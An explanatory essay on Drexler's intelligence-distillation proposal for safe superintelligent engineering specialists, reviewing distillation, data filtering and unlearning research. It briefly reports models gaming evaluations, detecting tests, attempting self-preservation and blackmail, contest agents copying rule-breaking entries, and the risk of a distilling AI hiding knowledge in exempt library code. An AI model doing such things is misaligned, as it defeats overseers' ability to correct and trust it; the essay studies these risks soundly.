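# Distilling superintelligent capabilities into specialist engineering systems, and whether modular design keeps them safe

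## The proposal and the terms it uses

Intelligence distillation is a proposed way to get engineering work from AI systems far more capable than people, without building a system that pursues its own aims in the world. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2024. A very capable AI system would first produce a compact learner that knows almost nothing. The AI system's operators would then teach copies of that learner separate technical specialties and join the resulting specialists into a system that designs things such as aircraft or circuits. MDL stands for minimum description length. A system's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it, and under an MDL criterion the best specification is the shortest one that still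 performs the required task.

Drexler was writing after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that AI systems more capable than people might become powerful agents that nobody can control, and that a real solution could take a long time to find. He asked what to do in the meantime. Interim measures could give researchers more time and let people gain experience with surprising technology. They might also put very capable problem-solvers to work on the control problem. The Future of Humanity Institute said in its announcement that how wide the range of safe applications might be "remains an open question".

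### What the proposal assumes

Drexler picked a deliberately hard case, with four conditions:

1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended, recursive improvement, meaning that AI systems can build better AI systems, which can build better ones again.
2. The contents and workings of these systems are effectively opaque.
3. Pressure to use them ensures that people will use them widely.
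4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems of superintelligent agency ready to implement.

This was a thought experiment in 2015, but it is less of one now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a survey of safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, report that AI developers use their internal models across the whole organisation, including to develop new models and to automate safety oversight. They also write that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. They list the plausibility and imminence of a runaway "intelligence explosion" among the things researchers need to assess.

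The proposal also depends heavily on an assumption outside the numbered list. Drexler supposes that the capacity for recursive improvement arrives before dangerous agency, so the AI system doing the distilling is not working against its operators. If it doesn't, he would return to an early, unproblematic checkpoint (a saved state of the system) and redevelop the capacity from there under control. This looks like the weakest part of the set-up. Bengio and colleagues describe models that find loopholes in their evaluations and can often tell when they are being tested, and controlled experiments in which models attempted self-preservation and blackmail. This evidence does not show that a current model would sabotage a distillation run. But returning to a safe checkpoint requires someone to know which checkpoint is safe, and under condition 2 nobody can determine that by looking inside the system.

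### Two paths and five techniques

Drexler sets two courses of development side by side:

| A path to unsafe AI agents | A path to low-risk AI tools |
|---|---|
| Open-ended, unguided recursive improvement | Measured, repeatable recursive improvement |
| A superintelligent system emerges | The product is a superintelligent learner with minimal content |
| It gains broad knowledge of the world | People tutor systems built from it in specialised knowledge |
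| It develops explicit, long-range goals | These systems explore solutions to given problems |
| It develops plans for action with global scope | They compute with assigned resources |
| It uses effective means to carry out its plans | They complete assigned tasks by delivering answers |

Much of the first step on the low-risk path is ordinary research practice. Researchers save the state of the system at intervals and record the steps that led to each interesting result, so that others can retrace and vary them. Drexler calls producing the minimal-content learner pivotal. By the bottom of the right-hand column, the system works on a problem chosen by others, uses the computing power they allot, and stops when it has an answer.

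He offers five techniques for staying on that path:

- **Intelligence distillation** controls what information the system contains at the start.
- **Knowledge metering** controls what information goes in while it learns.
- **Checkpoint/restart** controls what information it retains, because each task begins from the same saved state.
- **Focused curricula** control what each specialist becomes competent at.
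- **Modular architectures** control how specialists combine for practical tasks.

These measures act on what a system knows and how its parts connect, not on its motives, and this is how Drexler gets around the opacity in condition 2. An operator who cannot read a system's contents can still record everything that went into it, provided it started nearly empty. A specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain facts about that world, so a system that never received those facts and cannot infer them cannot form such a plan. The weak point is the assumption that the system cannot infer them. Drexler concedes that the reach of inference from informal knowledge of the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

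### Learning and competence

The scheme makes sense only if a system can be superb at learning while knowing next to nothing. The best-known early definition of machine superintelligence excludes such a system because it requires competence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He reasoned that designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

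Drexler responds with the example of infants, whom people consider intelligent because they can learn, even though they lack adult competence. He therefore uses "superintelligence" for both superhuman learning ability and the superhuman competencies that result from it. Used this way, the word doesn't imply which competencies a particular system has. A superintelligent learner could be unable to name a single country. Good's inference also fails, because a system can be superhuman at designing AI without surpassing people at law, persuasion or military strategy.

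Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a much longer report, made the same separation between learning and competence, but started from competence without learning. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect could still solve hard problems, and we would still recognise her intelligence. This split is routine in software, since each released version of an AI system can stay unchanged and perform tasks without learning anything further. The distinction matters to Drexler because it gives developers more ways to control AI systems. Someone who assumes that competence requires continual learning will picture every capable system as changeable and possibly unstable, and someone who assumes that a strong learner must already be competent will picture it as full of abilities nobody understands. A developer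 who accepts neither assumption can stop a competent system from learning and remove a learning system's existing abilities.

The scientist is a more convincing example than the infant, because many frozen experts exist and no empty superhuman learners do. Drexler could fairly say in 2015 that machine learning already separated knowledge from learning capability, since a compact specification trained on gigabytes of data yields megabytes of opaque numerical content. That remains true of the training algorithm. But a modern language model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples comes from the same training on web-scale text that gives it factual knowledge. The infant isn't really empty either. Drexler credits infants with strong built-in expectations about the abstract structure of language and only very weak ones about its concrete content, so the distilled learner would need to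 get equivalent expectations from somewhere.

### Tools, agents and strong agency

In Drexler's right-hand column, a tool is a system that takes an assigned problem and delivers an answer. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AI that supplants people, uses "Tool AI" for any AI that people can control and put to use, as opposed to one that competes with them or takes their place. The chapter warns that being a tool does not make an AI safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

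"Agent" now has a broad everyday meaning in AI. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the survey that Bengio and colleagues updated, defines an AI agent as one that can make plans to achieve goals, adaptively perform tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A coding assistant that edits files unattended for an hour meets this definition. A design system that spends all night proposing, simulating and revising a wing quite possibly would too.

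Drexler worries about strong agency, a much narrower category in which a system pursues long-range goals in the wider world and can plan and act effectively to achieve them. He gives no formal definition, but the left-hand column of his table lists the traits: broad world knowledge, explicit long-range goals, plans of global scope and effective means. The wing designer may run through thousands of steps without having any of these traits. Drexler leaves open how much of each trait makes a system dangerous and where the boundary lies between low-risk tools and high-risk agents.

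Song and colleagues classify AI systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). They follow a diagram from the essay *Keep the Future Human*, in which artificial general intelligence is the region where all three are high. Their example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which is highly intelligent within protein folding but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both autonomous and intelligent, but they judge its loss-of-control risk negligible because it could only drive. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control.

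Drexler's specialists belong next to AlphaFold on the diagram, and Song and colleagues list "domain distillation", alongside the removal of knowledge from trained models, as a way to limit generality. His other components fit the diagram less well. The diagram shows what a system can do now, so a distilled learner scores low before it has learned anything, even though copies of it could become competent at almost anything. Generality also returns when someone combines the specialists. The essay *Keep the Future Human* welcomes this, arguing that no single component would come close to general intelligence, while the composite would be broad and capable in a "strictly controllable way". Drexler is less sure. The general trend has also been away from narrow systems. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found that leading systems had risen in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that methods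 for avoiding hazardous capabilities were "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications".

### Two meanings of distillation

Most machine-learning researchers who read the word "distillation" will think of something other than Drexler's proposal. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, published a month before his report, gave the standard account of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct answers. If the teacher gives class i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is

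qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a "temperature". Raising T flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities on wrong answers become large enough to learn from. Those small numbers carry a good deal of what the teacher knows, for instance which handwritten 2s look a bit like 3s.

The method transfers knowledge very well, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it to leave knowledge out. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained without regularisation on the correct labels, made 146. Trained to match the large network's softened outputs, the smaller one made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, about 87%, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs for other digits. After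 they adjusted one number to correct the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. They chose the adjustment that gave the best results on the test set, so the 98.6% figure is somewhat inflated, but this does not affect the 87% figure.

Intelligence distillation aims to do the opposite, keeping the teacher's ability to learn and removing what the teacher has learned. Hinton and colleagues started each of their specialists from the full weights of a generalist network and adjusted them slightly, whereas Drexler would start each of his from a learner with almost no knowledge.

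Most current experiments test knowledge distillation. Drexler's version requires an AI system that can write better AI systems, and until recently nobody had anything close. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about whether a nearly empty learner can exist. Their results apply fully when a developer takes the easier route and trains a specialist on a broad model's outputs. They may also apply to what Drexler calls secondary distillation, an optional compression after teaching that keeps only what the specialist's tasks need, if a developer does this by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

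### The claim and its two reservations

Drexler's central claim is that distillation, specialisation and modular architecture could let people develop and use a range of engineering systems that perform at a superintelligent level, without a substantial risk of problems involving strong agency. He does not claim that this would prevent other dangers, such as a bridge with a miscalculated load or an excellent design for a weapon.

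He writes that even within those limits the techniques "cannot ensure safety". One reason is that someone could combine harmless specialists into a system with "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". His precedents for building broad ability out of narrow specialists are wholes that can do far more than any of their parts, including engineering teams, market economies and the brain, which has separate areas for sight, hearing and movement.

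Drexler's other reservation concerns means-ends reasoning, which works back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, then chair of Drexler's doctoral committee, told him that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might arrive at the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Drexler accepts that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of such reasoning, and that a system that formally follows his template could therefore still carry unacceptable risks.

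## Producing a compact learner from a stronger AI system

Nobody knows how to hand-code the learner Drexler describes, which starts with almost no knowledge. He therefore proposes having an AI system produce it, but that system probably contains a lot of knowledge the operators don't want.

### The Improve operator

Drexler writes the ability of AI systems to build better ones as an operator with three inputs: the system that does the work, the system it rewrites, and a metric that defines improvement. The simplest use is

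Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI

Here the base AI rewrites the object AI and produces a third system that scores higher on a broad set of tasks. This is plain recursive improvement. Drexler then changes the metric:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI

The base AI then searches for a smaller system that still performs adequately. If the tasks were questions about history, the smaller system would have to store historical facts. Drexler therefore proposes testing candidates after they have learned from a suitable curriculum, so a candidate can qualify even if it failed every test beforehand.

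The final version is

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The same system fills both roles, so it writes a compact counterpart to itself. To pass the tests, the product must be capable of open-ended learning and recursive improvement, like the original. The metric selects the shortest candidate that passes. The operators then "expand" this learner by teaching it general, recorded lessons in how to learn, and copy it for specialist training.

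An AI system that can make itself smarter could instead be asked to build a compact learner. Drexler treats this as an ordinary engineering assignment, similar to writing a compact program that can learn chess, and the system doesn't have to modify itself to do it. That is reasonable if the system does what its operators ask and none of its own aims carry over into the learner.

The initial AI produces the shortest learner it can construct with its resources, which may be much longer than the shortest possible one. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task if the programs' running time is unlimited. If running time is capped, exhaustive search would work in principle but is infeasible for programs of this size. If the AI delivers a 40 MB learner when a 15 MB one exists, the operators cannot know that a shorter one was possible, and the extra 25 MB could contain facts about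 the world.

### Why contingent facts should drop out

Vocabulary takes up many bits and is easy to teach, so a candidate without it is shorter and still passes. The learner also can't deduce from logic alone whether its users speak Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. Drexler applies the same reasoning to history, most of the content of academic fields such as biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured constants such as the mass of the electron.

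He expects the learner to retain some of the formal sciences, perhaps only implicitly: mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and systems science. Any general learner needs some of this knowledge because it has to weigh evidence and represent structure, and it could derive much of the rest given enough computing time. Distillation therefore can't keep a learner ignorant of mathematics, though it can leave out facts about the world, such as the existence of France.

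### Two different things to minimise

The usual MDL principle has a second term that Drexler's version lacks. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the simplest form, which chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, or model, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D using the model. For a neural network with weights θ, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) writes their sum as L(θ) − log Q_θ(y|x), where Q_θ(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct labels y for inputs x. The second term is small when the network predicts the labels well. Adding a bit to the description of the weights reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

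Drexler gives no formula beyond the operator, but his description amounts to this:

minimise L(learner), subject to score after the curriculum ≥ threshold

The curriculum adds no penalty here, and a learner gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. To see how much this matters, suppose a learning program is 10 MB, a vocabulary file is 50 MB, and there is a large collection of text to encode.

| Invented figures | Program alone | Program plus vocabulary |
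|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 10 MB | 60 MB |
| Text encoded with the model's help | 900 MB | 700 MB |
| Two-part total | 910 MB | 760 MB |
| Passes a language test after lessons? | Yes | Yes |
| Size under Drexler's metric | 10 MB | 60 MB |

The two-part metric favors keeping the vocabulary because it adds 50 MB to the model but saves 200 MB of text. Drexler's metric favors dropping it because the program passes the language test with or without it and is smaller without it. With a tenth of the text, however, the two-part total is 100 MB without the vocabulary and 130 MB with it, so that metric favors dropping it. If the operators give the language test without giving lessons first, the program fails without the vocabulary, so Drexler's metric favors keeping it.

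### What the metric leaves open

Drexler doesn't say exactly how to measure description length. He rejects Turing machines, the bare theoretical model of a computer, as impractical, and suggests a high-level programming language or an executable specification. The measured length depends on which is chosen. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes considerable freedom in specifying a two-part code, and shows that codes general enough to count as universal give the same minimum only up to an additive constant. The constant hardly matters for an enormous dataset, but it could dominate the measured length of one small learner, since someone could define a language in which a single command prints an English dictionary.

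The same problem arises with library routines. Drexler would let a description call opaque, packaged algorithms from a given library and count only each one's index number toward the description's length. That makes sense for a sorting routine, but if the library contained a pretrained language model, a three-line learner could include knowledge drawn from much of the internet. The operators would have to audit the library as strictly as the learner.

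The compute limit also affects what the learner stores. With unlimited time, a very short program can solve a huge range of problems by trying every possible program in turn. Under a tight limit, the shortest candidate that passes may have to store worked results instead of deriving them. A looser limit lets the learner store less knowledge because it has more compute for inference.

Finally, operators have to choose the lessons and tests. If the first lesson is in English, a candidate that knows no English can't learn from it, so optimizing for the metric will preserve knowledge of English. Drexler calls "learning to learn" an elastic concept. He says operators can assume "with high confidence" that a distilled learner lacks significant knowledge in areas not directly related to its tests, but that confidence is justified only if they have made all four choices well.

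A public contest gives some idea of how such rules work in practice. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a challenge to build the best language model that fits in 16 MB, including its training code, with at most ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. According to the contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, any outside data that a model needs during evaluation counts towards the limit. Standard software packages came pre-installed and did not count, so this contest also had a library that was exempt from the limit. Models were judged on how well they predicted unseen web text, so it was useful to spend some of the 16 MB on vocabulary. In that respect the contest resembles ordinary MDL more than Drexler's version.

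More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing the same invalid approach. People couldn't inspect every entry, so OpenAI built an AI triage bot to flag entries for human review. A base AI with the abilities Drexler assumes would search for loopholes much more thoroughly, and hiding knowledge in a free library routine is an obvious one to try.

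### The cognitive core

Nobody has run the Improve operator, but researchers have studied the related question of whether reasoning can be separated from stored facts in current models. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the idea its popular name, the "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict internet text, does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it develops internal algorithms for solving problems and learning from examples in its prompt. Karpathy wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which are the cognitive core.

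Karpathy guessed that about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would be enough for a core, compared with around a trillion in the leading models. He reasoned that most internet text is terrible, so a large model uses most of its capacity for memorization. He thought a core would probably be distilled from a much better model. It would still need some basic knowledge, because a system that has to look up everything can't get far in its own thinking. Karpathy's core would therefore contain much more knowledge than Drexler's learner, so a successful one would only partly support Drexler's idea.

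Patel argued that the human genome, which he put at three gigabytes, is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so evolution must have found an algorithm that does the learning. At two bits per DNA letter, the genome is closer to 750 MB. It is the best evidence that a compact description can produce a strong learner, although its size leaves out the cellular machinery that reads it, much as a program's size can leave out the libraries it uses. Karpathy agreed that some dramatic compression was happening. But he pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so genomes also encode finished skills, and he said he didn't know how to run evolution to get the same result.

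### A small model that reasons well

The most striking result for the cognitive core came in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters that matched much larger ones on several difficult reasoning tests:

| Test (score, %) | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
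| IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad-level mathematics | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench, programming | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

On LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of the model's 128 first attempts passed, one more than GPT-5.2 managed.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Reasoning with checkable answers consists of searching, satisfying constraints and correcting errors, and they think these procedures compress into a small reusable core. Broad knowledge, by contrast, needs many parameters because it includes so many separate facts and rare cases.

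The mathematics scores fit this well, but the other scores in the table fit less well. The gap between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 is almost as large on OJBench, a test of reasoning, as on GPQA-Diamond, which the paper uses as its test of knowledge. GPQA-Diamond also requires reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scores 76.2 on it. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from VibeThinker-3B's training, not its size. Raschka adds in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the comparison scores come from published reports and leaderboards, not from one shared test set-up.

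For Drexler's purposes, the bigger limitation is that Xu and colleagues started with a pretrained coding model, which they then trained on worked solutions from stronger teacher models. They show that a small system can hold a great deal of reasoning ability, but they did not start with an empty system or try to produce one.

### How much a small model can still know

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) measured factual knowledge more directly, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the year an institution was founded. Even if the year is known to fall within a 500-year span, specifying it takes about 9 more bits. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

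Li then checked whether newer models hold more facts for their size. Under the "Densing Law", an earlier finding, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, which would imply a rise of 0.0129 a month in the accuracy score. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training keeps fitting more skill into a given number of parameters, but it hasn't done the same for facts. This is good evidence that skill and facts behave differently under compression, and Drexler's metric depends on that difference.

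A small model can still hold many facts. According to the same work, models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of VibeThinker-3B could hold 0.75 to 1.5 GB of facts, and Karpathy's billion-parameter core could hold 250 to 500 MB. Either could contain the invented 50 MB vocabulary several times over. A distilled learner would have to be much smaller than today's small models before we could infer much about what it doesn't know from its size alone.

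### Cutting facts out, or never storing them

Instead of training a small model, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to remove memorised material from an existing one. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined how sharply a model's errors rise when its weights change slightly. Averaged over many texts, the weight components that many inputs share show high curvature, while those that serve only a few memorised items look flat. They removed the flat components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The share of memorised passages that it could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities held up to very different degrees:

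| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |

The first three rows are encouraging for Drexler, but the last is a problem. Arithmetic belongs to the formal sciences, which the method should preserve, yet performance fell more on arithmetic than on factual recall. In one word problem the edited model set out the same correct steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or was using narrow, specialised circuits to calculate them. Common facts were also hard to remove. Accuracy in naming a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. So this method removes rarely used material,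 whatever its subject, and keeps the well-known facts about the world that an operator might most want to remove.

Other teams try to stop facts from entering the weights. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) excludes looked-up factual values from the training objective, so that the model learns to query a database instead of memorising them. The resulting models are competitive with considerably larger ones on standard tests. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the method to a more flexible index and trains the model to decide when to consult it. An operator could in principle detach or edit the external store, although knowledge outside the factual spans chosen for exclusion would stay in the weights.

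*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) also moves fixed knowledge into a lookup table, Engram, but for efficiency. The early layers no longer have to reconstruct familiar facts, which leaves more of the network's depth for reasoning. The knowledge stays in the system, and the design reduces the resources needed to add more. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports a compact model that does well on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K without pretraining on the usual trillions of words. It suggests pairing small reasoning models with separate stores of facts but does not implement this.

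Saponati, in *building a cognitive core 1*, set out to build a core by training models of 0.8 billion parameters on mathematical text. The models reached the same scores with about 2.5 to 6 times less text when another model of the same size had first rewritten it to make the reasoning easier to follow. Training on the rewritten text also made the models better at using examples in a prompt, which is a modest form of learning. None of these tests measured how little the models knew about everything else.

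### Whether reasoning needs remembered examples

Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn a reasoning technique from concrete cases and generalise it only after a lot of practice. Perhaps the technique depends on those cases, and removing them would remove it too. Large models also seem to form better abstractions. A small model shown questions about dogs may activate only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such broad concepts and they don't fit into a small network, a strong small core may be impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, similarly says that a version of himself who was equally smart but knew far less would in practice be kind of dumb.

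For mathematics and programming contests, where the problem states nearly everything the solver needs, VibeThinker-3B is strong evidence against the argument about size. It doesn't weaken the argument about examples, because the model was trained on a vast number of them. Mowshowitz's point is weaker against Drexler, who always meant the learner to be taught before it was used. A specialist in aircraft structures, for example, would be taught about materials and past failures.

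If Goedecke is right about examples, distillation could still succeed, because candidates without the necessary examples would fail the learning tests and be rejected. But the learner would be larger and would contain remembered cases that the operators hadn't chosen and couldn't read, which would weaken the reason for starting with an empty system. The most helpful experiment would be to teach a stripped-down model an unfamiliar technical field from scratch and see whether it learns as well as the large model it came from. The work on small models and separate memories provides little evidence on this, since it mostly measures how well a system performs after training on a great deal of text.

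*A Technique of Pure Reason*, a 2025 forum essay predicting models of this kind, says the practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to train a capable model without also training it to memorise. It also argues that such models would be easier to oversee, because a model that depends on outside sources for its facts has to request them, and the requests give people a readable record of what it is thinking about. A nearly empty learner would offer the same benefit, as long as nobody let it build up a large memory of its own.

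### The product is still a general learner

To pass the tests in the final Improve step, a candidate must be able to learn without a fixed limit and help build better AI systems. With unrestricted internet access, a candidate that passed could learn the languages, history and politics that the operators deliberately left out, probably faster than any existing system.

The learner's small size would make this worse. At a few hundred megabytes, it would fit on a memory stick, and a thief who copied it could teach it anything. The original AI would still exist after the distillation, with all its knowledge, and would need guarding too.

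## Deciding what a specialist is allowed to know

Knowledge metering has to prevent a distilled learner from acquiring knowledge that distillation left out. Drexler would audit both the general lessons in how to learn and the specialised lessons given to each copy. The general lessons need closer checking because every specialist inherits what they contain.

### The procedure

Drexler explains what metering should achieve but doesn't set out the steps. For a specialist in heat shielding for hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, operators would have to do roughly this:

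1. List what the task needs, such as heat conduction, high-speed airflow, material properties and numerical methods.
2. List what to withhold: named people and organisations, politics, computer security, and the system's own situation, meaning who runs it and how they test and monitor it.
3. Filter the curriculum against both lists.
4. Question the trained specialist about the withheld subjects, to find leaks.
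5. Look for withheld facts that the specialist could work out from permitted ones.

The two lists soon conflict. A paper on ceramic tiles names its authors, their employer and a funding agency, and may describe the accident that prompted the research. An editor can easily delete the names, but the accident is harder to cut because engineers learn a lot from failures, and a useful account of a failure usually explains what people were trying to do.

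Drexler would start with a nearly empty learner and add approved material. In the experiments so far, researchers have started with a huge collection of web text and removed material from it. Any subject they overlook stays in the collection, whereas a subject overlooked under Drexler's method would never be added. The experiments therefore test a harder task than the one he proposes, although his operators would still need to find stray facts in the material they approve.

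### Removing medicine from the training data

The most detailed results come from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to prevent language models from learning medicine while keeping them competent in neighbouring fields such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because the models they could afford to train are too weak to show a measurable difference on those subjects themselves. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

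Rathi and Radford compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter works on single tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, so it can filter out a phrase about hepatitis vaccines and keep the rest of a page about farming. The stricter version, called removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The milder version keeps the token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it.

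They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model with token removal, the unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the compute that the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth.

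| 1.8-billion-parameter models | Token removal | Document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown on medical text | over 7,000-fold | about 30-fold |
| Score on two medical exams | around chance | around chance |
| After training to refuse only medical questions | refuses them twice as often as the unfiltered model | refuses ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones |

Both filters became more effective as the models grew. On everyday health questions, token filtering made answers 10 to 20 times less correct (the paper gives both figures). For example, one model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores held steady in non-scientific subjects and in the rest of science, except that biology scores fell slightly under token filtering.

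Token filters do better than document filters because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in English pages. A document filter has to discard the whole English page or keep the French.

For Drexler's purposes, the difficulty is labelling the text accurately. Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens in a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, and then trained a small classifier on the sample. Their best classifier disagreed with these labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even slightly more random error made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this somewhat weakened the abilities they wanted to keep.

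They also relied on labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they note that such labellers become harder to find as models grow. A superintelligent learner would have no labeller far more capable than itself. The only system able to judge what the learner could infer from a text might be the AI that produced the text, and operators who relied on that AI would be trusting one opaque system to decide what another may know.

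### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had already filtered documents for larger models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspect terms, which was 8.42% of the main collection. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

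The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, with no apparent loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tested relearning by training the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods for removing knowledge after the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is still a modest amount. Someone able to run 10,000 steps could probably run more, though good material on a dangerous subject might be expensive to collect.

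Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice test of biothreat knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built one version without the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Operators who check a specialist with a poorly designed test could easily mistake test-taking skill for knowledge the specialist was meant to lack.

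The filter failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one, so they could still use facts they hadn't learned in training. Drexler wants strong learners, so his specialists would be at least as good at this. Operators would therefore have to control the information that arrives with each job as well as the training material.

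The team mixed deliberately wrong biology into the last phase of training and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In many cases it raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions, perhaps because the invented documents made them more familiar with biology in general.

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than others. Earlier attempts to remove toxic text produced models that were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. If so, operators can add the names of governments to the list of things to withhold, but they can't expect to prevent deception by adding it to the list.

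### How much gets through

A filter with a low error rate can still let through a lot of forbidden text. Suppose 0.5% of a collection is forbidden, and the filter catches 99% of that but wrongly discards 1% of everything else. The first column below is for a collection on the scale of those used to train language models, and the second is for a curriculum of about 100 textbooks.

| Invented figures | Web-scale collection | Textbook curriculum |
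|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| Forbidden tokens before filtering | 5 billion | 50,000 |
| Forbidden tokens left afterwards | 50 million | 500 |
| Useful tokens discarded | about 10 billion | about 100,000 |

Fifty million tokens is roughly 400 books' worth of forbidden text. Losing 10 billion useful tokens matters less, since it is only 1% of the collection. But two thirds of what the filter discards is therefore harmless, so an inspector who samples the discards learns little about what the filter misses. A 99% catch rate is also not easy to reach. At 90%, the large collection would keep 500 million forbidden tokens.

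The best argument for Drexler's order of work is in the textbook column. One person could read 10 million tokens in about 500 hours, so a team could check every line of the curriculum instead of trusting a classifier. Today's models need far more text than that, but a much stronger learner might need only 10 million tokens.

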